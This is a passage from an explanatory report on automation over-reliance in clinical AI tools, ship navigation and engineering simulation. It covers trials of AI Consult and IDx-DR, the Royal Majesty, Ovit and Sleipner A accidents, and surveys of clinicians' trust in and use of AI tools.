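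The trial gave no sign that the tool was unsafe. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and did not establish that care with the tool was as safe as care without it.

The physicians also assessed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Because the advice was usually sound, most of these unjustified responses were probably under-reliance.

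That result leaves out the errors most relevant to complacency. The physicians reviewed only red alerts in this part of the study, so they could not count cases where GPT-4o showed a green tick and the officer overlooked a problem. Any such mistakes would have added to the treatment failures, but nobody could have told them apart from the rest.

The trial also did not test the officers' skills without the tool afterwards. In the earlier study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. The officers may have learned to give better care, or only to write notes that set off fewer alerts. The same study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Several of its authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

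### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save sight. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold by Digital Diagnostics as *LumineticsCore*, to detect this damage in primary care. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image, which is an example of planned delegation.

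The FDA authorised the system only for adults who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinal damage from it, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Staff must take the pictures with one model of camera, and they must not use the system to look for diabetes itself or for any other eye disease.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and experts graded them. The system found 87% of the people with more than mild eye damage and cleared 91% of the others. An almost identical system had found 97% in a laboratory test, partly because experts there had judged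 the same simple images as the software. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of people with this damage, when it missed 13% in the trial.

Before making a diagnosis, the software checks whether the pictures are usable. If they are out of focus or show the wrong area, it alerts the operator within seconds, and the operator tries again. After repeated failures, it recommends drops to widen the pupil, which about a quarter of patients needed. The system gave a result for 96% of the patients whose specialist images the experts could grade.

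The other 33 patients got no result from the system, and ten of them had the disease. A clinic therefore needs a rule for missing results. Under the instructions in the FDA's summary, staff should retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. If staff had treated "no result" as "no disease", missed cases in the trial would have risen from 25 to 35. Referring all 33 would find the ten but also lead to 23 unnecessary appointments.

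Other products may have weaker checks on image quality. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), an Indian study of a different system, reports that human graders could not judge the images of 50 eyes, many of which had cataracts, but the software accepted nearly all of these images. A patient with a cataract could then receive an all-clear based on an unreadable image.

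Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* explains that each IDx-DR result also comes with an instruction to the doctor, either to refer the patient to an eye professional or to test again in 12 months. In the trial, 65 of the 238 people with a positive result did not have the disease. An eye specialist would have examined them before any treatment, so a false positive usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. The 25 people with a false negative would have been due for another test a year later, and none of them had the most advanced form of the disease.

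Reading too much into a clear result may be the riskier mistake. The system checks only for eye damage from diabetes. In the trial, it did not flag six of the eleven people who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma. A patient who is told that the eye test was clear may skip the examination that would have found the glaucoma.

Screening at an ordinary appointment reaches many more people than referral to a specialist. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an autonomous AI test at their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had the examination. A somewhat less accurate test would still find more disease if it reached four or five times as many people.

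### Which conditions make use safer

The four systems differ in what users can check and in what happens when the software finds nothing.

| | Who uses the system | What the user can check | What should happen when it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECG software** | The doctor who ordered the test | The trace, with varying skill | The doctor reads the trace anyway |
| **Stroke alerts** | The stroke team and radiologist | The scan, often in a hurry | The radiologist reads the scan, but later |
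| **AI Consult** | A clinical officer | The patient and the officer's own notes | The officer carries out the original plan |
| **Retinal screening** | Primary care staff | Little beyond the quality of the pictures | The patient has another test in 12 months |

No study has compared these arrangements directly, and the diseases differ too much to rank the arrangements by the number of patients harmed. But the evidence suggests why some arrangements leave more room for error than others.

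Researchers tested AI Consult and IDx-DR with the people who would use them. The IDx-DR trial measured the mistakes that remain when nobody checks the diagnosis, so a clinic that follows the instructions does not depend on staff to catch errors. Accuracy figures for ECG or stroke software on its own are less informative because they leave out what a hurried doctor does with the output.

Users are also safer if they can check the system against their own evidence. Njeri could listen to the baby's heart. Primary care doctors can look at the ECG trace, but the Swedish doctors often could not see what was wrong with the software's reading of it. For them, asking a cardiologist worked much better than rereading the trace might have. Lindow and colleagues suggest having experts at the anticoagulation service re-read the ECG whenever a patient starts treatment. This would use specialists' time where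 a false diagnosis does the most harm, but it would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed.

Staff also need clear instructions for when a system does not report a problem. Stroke software and IDx-DR can both miss disease, but IDx-DR gives separate results for a negative screen and an image it could not assess, and staff have a rule for each. A stroke team that receives no alert may not know which arteries the software examined. The safest rule is probably to wait for the radiologist's reading before ruling out a blockage.

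All these safeguards depend on the patient being able to reach a specialist. In the trial with young people, only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye professional, though the figure in the comparison group was just 22%. In Rwanda, immediate AI-supported results raised attendance at referral appointments from 39.6% to 51.5%, but almost half of patients still went without the examination they needed. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026), which pooled such studies, credits the improvement to counselling and help with appointments as well as to the software. If a clinic cannot arrange these appointments, the disease it detects will go untreated.

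## Industrial accidents and workplace case studies

When nobody catches a clinical system's mistake, it is often impossible to find out later what the user looked at. Accident investigators can usually learn more, because they examine the equipment and question the crew or the designers to work out what other evidence was available and why nobody used it.

### A cruise ship steering by estimates

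On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board listed the officers' over-reliance on automated navigation among the probable causes.

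The ship's navigation system had worked well for more than three years. A GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals, accurate to within 100 metres. The autopilot used that position to keep the ship on its planned route, correcting for wind and current, and the radar screen showed the officers where the ship was on a map of the route.

About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to the GPS antenna began to come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading since the last known point. These estimates did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The error grew by about half a mile an hour for more than 33 hours.

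The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then displaying "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters. However, it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark because they expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank or unchanging data.

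The officers relied on a different alarm, a loud one on the autopilot that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. On earlier voyages, when something blocked the satellite signal, this alarm had usually gone off and the map had jumped on the screen. The officers therefore had reason to think that a GPS failure would be obvious. This time the alarm was comparing two estimates based on the same compass and speed data, so the estimates agreed and the alarm did not sound.

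The ship also had Loran-C, which finds a position from radio stations on land. It was working and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the figures from the GPS receiver and so copied its error. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship must have been many miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

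At about 6.45 pm the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but the map wrongly showed the ship on course, so he told the master they had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, had more warning. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then some high red lights on Nantucket that are not normally visible from the shipping lanes, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acted on none of these reports. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and a 12-mile range would have shown him the island. A depth alarm could have warned him perhaps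 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

These officers were specialists. The master had been at sea for 32 years, and all of them knew how to find a ship's position from buoys, lights and depths. Like the radiologist in the opening example, they already had the skills to catch the error. The second officer's false report is a more serious failing than over-reliance, though he apparently gave it because he believed the map.

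The NTSB explained the officers' behaviour partly by citing laboratory research, including the experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people watched gauges, so the accident does not independently confirm that research. It does show that a cross-check can look independent when both sides depend on the same data, a danger those experiments did not test.

### A tanker on a route nobody had checked

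In September 2013 the tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, a well-marked shoal in the Dover Strait, while following a planned route that went straight over it. The ship floated free after about three hours with only superficial damage. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) describes a crew who could not properly use their navigation system.

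The ship used an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which had replaced its paper charts. An ECDIS shows the ship's position on a chart, checks a planned route for hazards and sounds alarms near shallow water. The third officer, on his first contract since qualifying, planned the route. He looked for dangers by zooming in on each leg and missed the bank. Neither the master nor the second officer, who was the ship's navigator, checked his work.

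The software's route check listed the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. When investigators showed the officers that page after the accident, the officers thought the route was safe because the words "no alarms" appeared near the bottom. Those words referred to the data coming into the system, not the route.

Several other safeguards were useless because of how someone had set them or left them.

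| Safeguard | What it was for | Its condition on Ovit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | Shows where the water becomes too shallow | Left at the factory setting of 30 metres, when 20 would have been right |
| Shallow-water alarm | Warns before the ship crosses that contour | Almost certainly disabled by another setting |
| Off-route alarm | Warns when the ship strays from its route | Set to a distance of zero, so it meant nothing |
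| Sound | Draws attention to any alarm | Not working, and possibly never had |
| Detailed chart | Shows local hazards | On board, but the officers were using a general chart |

The chief officer of the tanker Ovit was on watch during the approach and used the electronic chart display (ECDIS) only to check whether the ship was on its planned track. Bars across the screen indicated that the chart might be leaving out important details, but he did not know what they meant. The lights on the buoys beside the bank would have been visible about 25 minutes before the grounding. A cadet on lookout saw flashing lights but did not report them. On shore, an alarm alerted the coastguard, but an unqualified operator who was busy with another ship silenced it without warning Ovit. When the tanker stopped, the chief officer thought its engines had failed, and he took 19 minutes to realise that it was aground.

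The Ovit case is often a better example of missing competence than of over-reliance on an accurate system. The ECDIS displayed a bad route that a colleague had entered, and its one assessment of that route was correct. The officers relied too much on the displayed route and made too little use of the other information available from the system.

The system also made the officers' lack of skill hard to notice, because a ship that follows its planned route looks well navigated even if an unskilled officer planned the route. All the deck officers had certificates from a general ECDIS course and from a course on the ship's particular model. The master had learned little from the second course because he was embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers. An industry inspector who visited ten days before the grounding recorded that the officers held training certificates and that the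 passage plan was well prepared. The MAIB points out that many inspectors have no ECDIS training.

After a similar grounding in 2008, in which none of the officers had learned to use the ECDIS, MAIB had recommended adding ECDIS training to international standards of competence. Ovit's officers did have training. MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017) describes a ship that ran onto a sandbank while following a route an officer had recently revised on the ECDIS. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* concerns a ship that hit a shoal in 2020 and was later scrapped. Its crew had taken the mandatory courses but had not gained the skills to use their ECDIS safely, and they failed to recognise the hazard even when a local fishing boat warned them. These cases suggest that a certificate is weak evidence of competence. They do not show that the courses are useless, because nobody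 investigates the ships whose crews used their training to avoid a shoal.

### A platform with an unflagged weak point

Engineers who design a structure on a computer cannot check it by eye until someone builds it, whereas the crews of both ships could have looked out of the window. On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a test. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The base was destroyed, at a total cost of about $700 million.

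The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. The small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, were open to the sea at the top, so the water inside pressed hard on their walls. When the base had almost reached its greatest planned depth, one of these walls failed in shear, meaning that the load made one part of the wall slide past the part next to it.

The designers had calculated the forces with finite-element analysis. The software divides a structure into a mesh of blocks, called elements, calculates approximately how each one deforms and pushes on its neighbours, and combines the results. The approximation is usually good when the elements are small and regular, but it can be poor when they are large or distorted, especially where forces change sharply over a short distance. The designers used about 23,000 elements for the whole base. At the tricell walls, the calculated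 shear forces were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

Barry (2013), in *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, explains how the error arose. The elements around the tricells were skewed, and the program gave only one stress value for each. To estimate the stress at the end of a wall, the analysts fitted a curve to these values and extended it. The estimate was too low because they should have used a straight line instead of a curve.

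A calculation on paper would have exposed the mistake. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, uses a simplified tricell wall five metres across. The water presses evenly on the wall, so each end carries half the load. The real wall failed under about 65 metres of water, which presses with about 65 tonnes on every square metre, so each end of the simplified wall would carry about 160 tonnes per metre of height. An analysis that gave 53% of the right answer would show about 85 tonnes.

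A finer mesh would have helped Sleipner's designers, but they also had to know which of the program's outputs to trust. When NAFEMS calculated the shear from the stresses in the program's output, even the finest mesh gave results that differed by about 20%, depending on where they were measured. The forces at the corners of the elements gave the exact answer with a coarse mesh.

### Why nobody did the calculation

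The software also influenced which calculations the engineers did by hand. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes how it checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, then identified the critical ones for engineers to check themselves. The ends of the tricell walls were not among those identified, because one part of the analysis understated the shear and another overstated the strength of the walls. The engineers wrongly assumed that places the software had not identified were safe, like a stroke team that takes the absence of an alert to mean there is no clot.

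Because of these two errors, the design method predicted that the wall would hold until the water above it was 120 metres deep, nearly twice the depth at which it failed. But calculating the forces correctly would not have been enough to save the platform. According to Oil & Gas Journal, investigators for Statoil, the oil company that commissioned the platform, found that the corner joints needed a separate analysis that nobody had done. The steel bars across the joint were also too short. Collins and colleagues calculated that bars about half a metre longer would have let the tricell withstand another 20 metres of water.

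People outside the design team had fewer chances to find the error than on earlier platforms. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on company documents and interviews, reports that Sleipner A was the first platform of its kind for which the builder, Norwegian Contractors, ran the main analysis itself. An outside offer had allowed twice as much time for the work. Statoil wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on design reviews and relied more on the builder's quality checks. An independent firm reviewed only the documents that Statoil selected. The formal quality procedures were expensive and mainly showed that people had followed them.

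### Should non-specialists run simulations?

Simulation software has become easy enough to use that companies can give it to design engineers who are not specialists in analysis. A designer can then test a bracket in an hour instead of waiting a week for a specialist, and may discard a weak design before anyone has spent money on it. The objection is that the program will produce a convincing picture of the stresses even if the mesh is poor, and a designer who has no idea what the answer should be cannot tell a good result from a bad one.

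Sleipner A does not clearly show whether specialists or non-specialists are more prone to over-reliance. Its analysts were experienced and, according to Wackers, had used the same software in ten large studies. Yet a professor of marine engineering told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. If so, catching the error required only basic mechanics, with no special knowledge of the software. A designer who always estimated the answer first might have been safer than an experienced analyst who did not.

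Basic mechanics has limits. The shear in a tricell wall is easy to work out by hand, but the bending depends on how much the corner flexes, so NAFEMS could calculate only an upper limit for it by hand. Its hand estimate of the force along the wall was about 10% too low. In a more complicated structure, a designer may not be able to make even a rough estimate, and a specialist is most useful in those cases.

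Ivar (1997), writing for the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, concluded from the accident that teaching should put more emphasis on basic structural mechanics and that commercial software should be required to warn users automatically when there is a risk of error. The first seems more dependable, since Ovit's ECDIS gave a warning that the officer who saw it did not understand.

A company could also deliberately delegate simulation work to designers who are not specialists. A specialist would prepare a simulation template for one type of part, choose the mesh, and limit the shapes and loads that designers could enter. As with retinal screening, most of the checking would happen before the non-specialist started, but designers could still gradually start using the template for parts it was not built for.

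### When the software goes away

After the Sleipner A platform sank, Statoil could not wait for engineers to find every flaw in the software, because it had promised to deliver gas by October 1993. The designers went back to the hand methods they had used for the first platforms of this type, about 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole replacement by hand and builders had finished most of it. The gas arrived on time, which was possible only because enough people still knew the old methods.

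Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an accounting firm that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants found that they could no longer do routine tasks that the software had handled for them. The loss had been hard to see while the software was running, because the work was still getting done.

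Like the Polish endoscopists' results, the accounting firm's case suggests that a firm can learn how much skill its staff have kept only by watching them work unaided. The accountants' difficulty is in some ways easier to interpret, because they knew they were struggling, while an endoscopist who misses a polyp doesn't know it. But a case study of one firm cannot show how common the problem is. It is also hard to tell whether an accountant has lost a skill (deskilling) or never learned it (never-skilling). The difference matters for training, because an accountant who once knew a method may need only a reminder, while one who never knew it needs to be taught.

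### The trouble with hindsight

Wackers rejects the usual account of Sleipner A and argues that the designers made no error, because they broke no clear rule and made choices that seemed sound at the time. The "errors" became visible only once investigators knew that the platform had sunk and looked for a cause. One senior engineer recognised the weakness in the tricells when an accident committee showed him their geometry, but by then he knew that something had failed.

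Wackers has a point that the missing check looks easier in hindsight. Calculating the shear in one wall takes a few minutes, but the designers had thousands of places to consider, and people knew which one to check only after the accident. But it goes too far to say that there was no error, because the calculated force was about half the true one, whether or not anyone knew it. The designers also had a reason to look there, since Wackers reports that cracks had appeared in the tricell corners of a platform in the 1970s.

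Accident reports are a biased sample, because investigators study voyages that end badly. If crews failed to compare GPS with a second system on 90% of voyages, and this made no difference to safety, investigators would still find that the crew had skipped the comparison in about nine groundings out of ten. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35, but without knowing how many crews on safe voyages had the same gaps, nobody can say how much those gaps raised the risk. Accident reports also leave out the groundings that GPS and electronic charts have prevented.

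An investigation can still establish what happened on a particular ship. The Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty, for example, showed the right position, so an officer who compared it with the GPS receiver late in the voyage would have seen the error. But one accident cannot show how often skipping the comparison ends in a grounding, or whether better equipment has made crews more likely to skip it.

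Hindsight also affects the words investigators choose. The MAIB wrote that Ovit's master showed "an astounding level of complacency" by staying in his cabin when the chief officer phoned about an engine alarm. The criticism may be fair, but it does not explain why he stayed there. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error, objected in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as complacency often replace one label with another and are difficult to prove wrong. This is close to Merritt and colleagues' complaint about circularity.

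The objection is strongest when the accident is the only evidence. Manzey and colleagues avoided the problem in the laboratory by setting a standard for checking in advance. Investigators can do something similar by comparing what a crew did with the rules in force before the accident. On the Royal Majesty, company rules required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify a method or require them to compare the GPS and Loran-C positions. The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, as the master had asked. This fell short of the 30-minute rule, but plotting the GPS position twice as often would only have put more wrong positions on the chart.

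## What users report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews let researchers ask people why they follow, ignore or switch off a decision-support system while they are still using it, rather than only after an accident. But people are poor judges of how carefully they check. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some students could not correctly recall readings they had just opened. Users' accounts of their reliance are therefore most useful when researchers have also measured it.

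### Endoscopists who switched the system off

Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe, the software that marks suspected polyps during a colonoscopy. They chose people at early, middle and late stages of their careers. None of them relied on the software alone, but the three groups used it very differently.

The early-career endoscopists relied most on the polyp-detection software. They described it as extra eyes, felt less afraid of missing a polyp and often responded to every alert, even for tiny polyps that may not matter. The mid-career endoscopists searched for polyps themselves and used the software as a second check, though they took considerable time to learn which alerts to ignore. Most of the late-career endoscopists stopped using it. They said it rarely found a polyp they had overlooked and its false alarms distracted them. Several tried it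 again every few months and still found it disruptive.

These accounts complicate the claim that experts become complacent, because experts can't become complacent about a system they have switched off. Most of the late-career group were more likely to rely on the software too little, and so miss a polyp it would have marked. Experts who keep using a system may also trust it more than those who stop, so a study of experienced users could overstate how common complacency is among experts in general. The Polish endoscopists were also very experienced, but they had less choice because their system came on automatically. Experts may be more prone to complacency where a hospital makes the system part of every examination, and to under-reliance where they can turn it off.

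That is only a possibility, because the study interviewed 13 people, about four at each career stage. The interviews did not measure anyone's detection rate, so we can't tell whether the late-career endoscopists were right that the software added little for them. Two participants did not fit the pattern, and both worked mainly in research, so interest in new technology may matter as well as experience. Barkun and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

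Calafiore reports that the gain in detection at the US veterans' hospitals did not depend on how long ago an endoscopist had qualified. This fits the pattern poorly, because senior endoscopists should have gained less if most of them had switched the device off.

People may also use a system without trusting it. Some of the Canadians doubted that the software was much good but kept using it because they expected later versions to improve. Barkun and colleagues suspect that some may not have wanted to seem resistant to progress.

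Early-career doctors do not necessarily accept every mark the software makes. In *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of US doctors training in gastroenterology, 72% agreed at least somewhat that CADe raises detection rates. But 60% also thought it makes examinations longer, and nearly all of those blamed the time spent double-checking false alarms. Such checking protects against commission errors but does not help doctors find polyps that the software has not marked.

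### An AI result against a familiar test

Interviews cannot easily show whether doctors discount a system because it uses AI or because they think it is inaccurate. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, separated these two reasons by comparing an AI tool with an ordinary test of the same accuracy.

Researchers asked 372 Danish primary care physicians about six fictional patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. The researchers told some physicians, chosen at random, that the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and told the others that it came from an approved AI tool that analysed the patient's records. Both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%,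 and the physicians knew this.

The physicians gave more weight to the dipstick than to the AI tool. They changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points with the dipstick and about 10.9 with the AI tool. About 34% of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

Physicians also misjudged what a negative AI result meant. At this sensitivity and specificity, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. The table shows how much a physician with an initial estimate of 50% should revise it under Bayes' rule, and how much physicians would revise it according to the researchers' statistical model of their answers.

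| Estimated chance of infection, starting from 50% | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayes' rule** | 67% | 25% |
| **Physicians with the dipstick** | 68% | 23% |
| **Physicians with the AI tool** | 65% | 35% |

Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick test helps rule out an infection, but nobody had taught them a similar rule for the AI tool. Even those who took the tool seriously gave too little weight to its negative results, so telling people a system's error rates may not be enough to get them to weigh its results correctly.

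Physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. This kind of under-reliance can harm patients, because more of them would take antibiotics they probably did not need.

Huang and colleagues asked the physicians what they had considered. Those who mostly ignored the AI tool were more likely to express distrust or complain that they could not see how it worked. One called it "not a real tool but a computer program". Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning blame to individual doctors.

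The Danish results do not follow the Canadian pattern. Neither physicians' age nor the quality of their prescribing predicted whether they would use the tool, but they were more likely to use it if their clinics already did more consultations by video and email.

Two equally accurate results may not add equally to what a physician already knows. The AI tool used the patient's history, some of which the physician had just read, so its result might have partly repeated that information. A careful physician could have given the result less weight for this reason, but when the researchers tested for this directly, they found that the physicians did not.

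In that test, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told some of them that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the second result was redundant. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the results were independent. For patients with weak symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as after the same AI result alone. They had counted the same evidence twice, much as the autopilot alarm on the Royal Majesty compared two estimates based on the same data. Physicians can therefore underweight an AI result when they see it alone and overweight it when a second result repeats it.

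The physicians had no experience of the AI tool because it was imaginary. In a real clinic, some caution about a new tool's advertised accuracy is sensible, but the researchers had asked the physicians to take it as given. The experiment shows how much physicians rely on a system when they first encounter it. Their reliance could grow after a year of correct answers, so someone who under-relies on a system at first may later over-rely on it.

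### Worry about losing skills

In June 2026 Lenharo reported that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the market research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients through online panels from 11 to 14 March 2026.

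Wolters Kluwer calls the survey nationally representative but does not report a response rate in its description of the method. People who join online panels may also be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points for doctors and seven for nurses, so the difference between the two professions could be due to chance.

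The survey measured how concerned people were about "deskilling", not whether they had lost any skill themselves. Among patients, 68% were also concerned, although they have no clinical skills of their own, so many respondents were probably thinking of clinicians in general. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes deskilling as a growing over-reliance that weakens clinicians' skills and their ability to spot poor recommendations. This description combines losing a skill with failing to use it, which also could not be distinguished in the Polish colonoscopy study.

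Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that its report lists among the sources clinicians use to check AI answers. Its figures may still be accurate, and another survey had similar findings. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* describes a 2026 survey in which 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about today's students and residents.

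People may worry less about a particular device than about AI in general. Only a quarter of the endoscopists surveyed in the veterans' hospitals worried about over-reliance on CADe, according to GI & Hepatology News.

Among the doctors and nurses Ipsos surveyed, 74% were concerned about deskilling, yet 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. At least 47% must therefore have held both views. The two views are compatible if these clinicians were worried about colleagues, trainees or their own future.

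About 77% of clinicians said they verify AI answers, but nobody gave them wrong answers to find, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. The medical students in the Australian prescribing experiment had instructions to check every alert but still missed most of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were wrong.

### Impressions compared with results

Users can also misjudge whether a system is helping them. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed 22 of the 24 endoscopists in a Stanford trial of computer-aided detection (CADe). The trial had found no benefit, but the endoscopists did not know that yet. Thirty-eight per cent thought the software had improved their detection of polyps and other growths, and 43% thought it had improved their overall performance. When they learned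 the result, 62% of those who answered a second survey were surprised.

The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at the veterans' hospitals, which used the same model of device. Yet 40% of the endoscopists surveyed saw no effect on their own rate, 46% saw a slight improvement, and 2.4% saw a marked one. Between about two-fifths and half of users believed the device had helped them find more, both where detection had improved and where it had not.

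An individual endoscopist could hardly have noticed the difference. Those with the device averaged about 130 colonoscopies each during the period Dominitz and colleagues studied after it arrived. A rise of 4.2 percentage points would mean finding adenomas in five or six more patients, and chance could easily change the total by that much. Endoscopists also never learn which of the marked polyps they would have found without the device. Some of the 40% may have been right about themselves, because an average gain can include people who gained nothing.

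The Stanford endoscopists were also inconsistent. Only 10% thought CADe had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. Watkins and colleagues concluded that impressions may be unreliable and that hospitals need to measure performance.

After hearing the results, the endoscopists with the highest original detection rates were more likely than the others to suspect that computer-aided detection (CADe) had led people to expose the lining of the bowel less carefully. This fits the theory that people who are good at checking have the most to lose from over-reliance. However, only six of the 21 respondents agreed that reduced care explained the results, and they were asked about endoscopists in general rather than their own practice.

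Users report more reliably on how a system affects their work. Half the endoscopists surveyed in the veterans' hospitals said that CADe raised too many false alarms, although they removed harmless tissue no more often than endoscopists without it. Both can be true because removals reflect only the false alarms that an endoscopist acted on. Alarms that someone dismisses in a second are not recorded, but enough of them can persuade a user to switch the system off, as some of the Canadians did.

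Users of AI Consult, the tool that reviews notes in Kenyan clinics, were more enthusiastic. Korom and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to the clinical officers in their earlier study. All 36 who answered about the tool said it improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Another 21 officers who had the tool did not respond. If none of them saw a benefit, the share reporting one would fall to 63%. Penda had coached the officers and told them how they ranked against colleagues in acting on alerts, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

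The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no significant fall in treatment failure, but the officers may still have been right. In the earlier study, doctors who reviewed the notes found fewer errors when officers had the tool. An officer can see that an alert led to a corrected prescription but cannot tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway, as most did.

Officers also sometimes liked the tool but didn't follow it. They gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated only one in eight. During the first month, they left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as colleagues who could not see the alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert later fell to 20%, half the other group's rate, but only after Penda had made the tool more reliable and begun coaching. Some officers were both enthusiastic and wary, and one wrote that the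 tool "improves quality but also can mislead".

Patients' reactions can be an even worse guide to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged the tool by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

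## Tested remedies and rules on who may use a system

Users are poor judges of how well they check a system's output, so the best test of a remedy is to count the errors they catch with and without it. Researchers have done this for several remedies aimed at specialists, mostly in short experiments. A remedy also has to address why users miss errors. A reminder to be careful might help a radiologist who has stopped checking, but not a nurse who doesn't know how to spot an error.

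### Getting specialists to check

Cognitive forcing designs try to stop people from accepting advice without forming an opinion of their own, which may happen when they see the advice first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 online participants, who used a simulated AI system to make meals lower in carbohydrates. One design asked for the participant's own answer first, one delayed the advice, and one gave it only on request. Participants over-relied less with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

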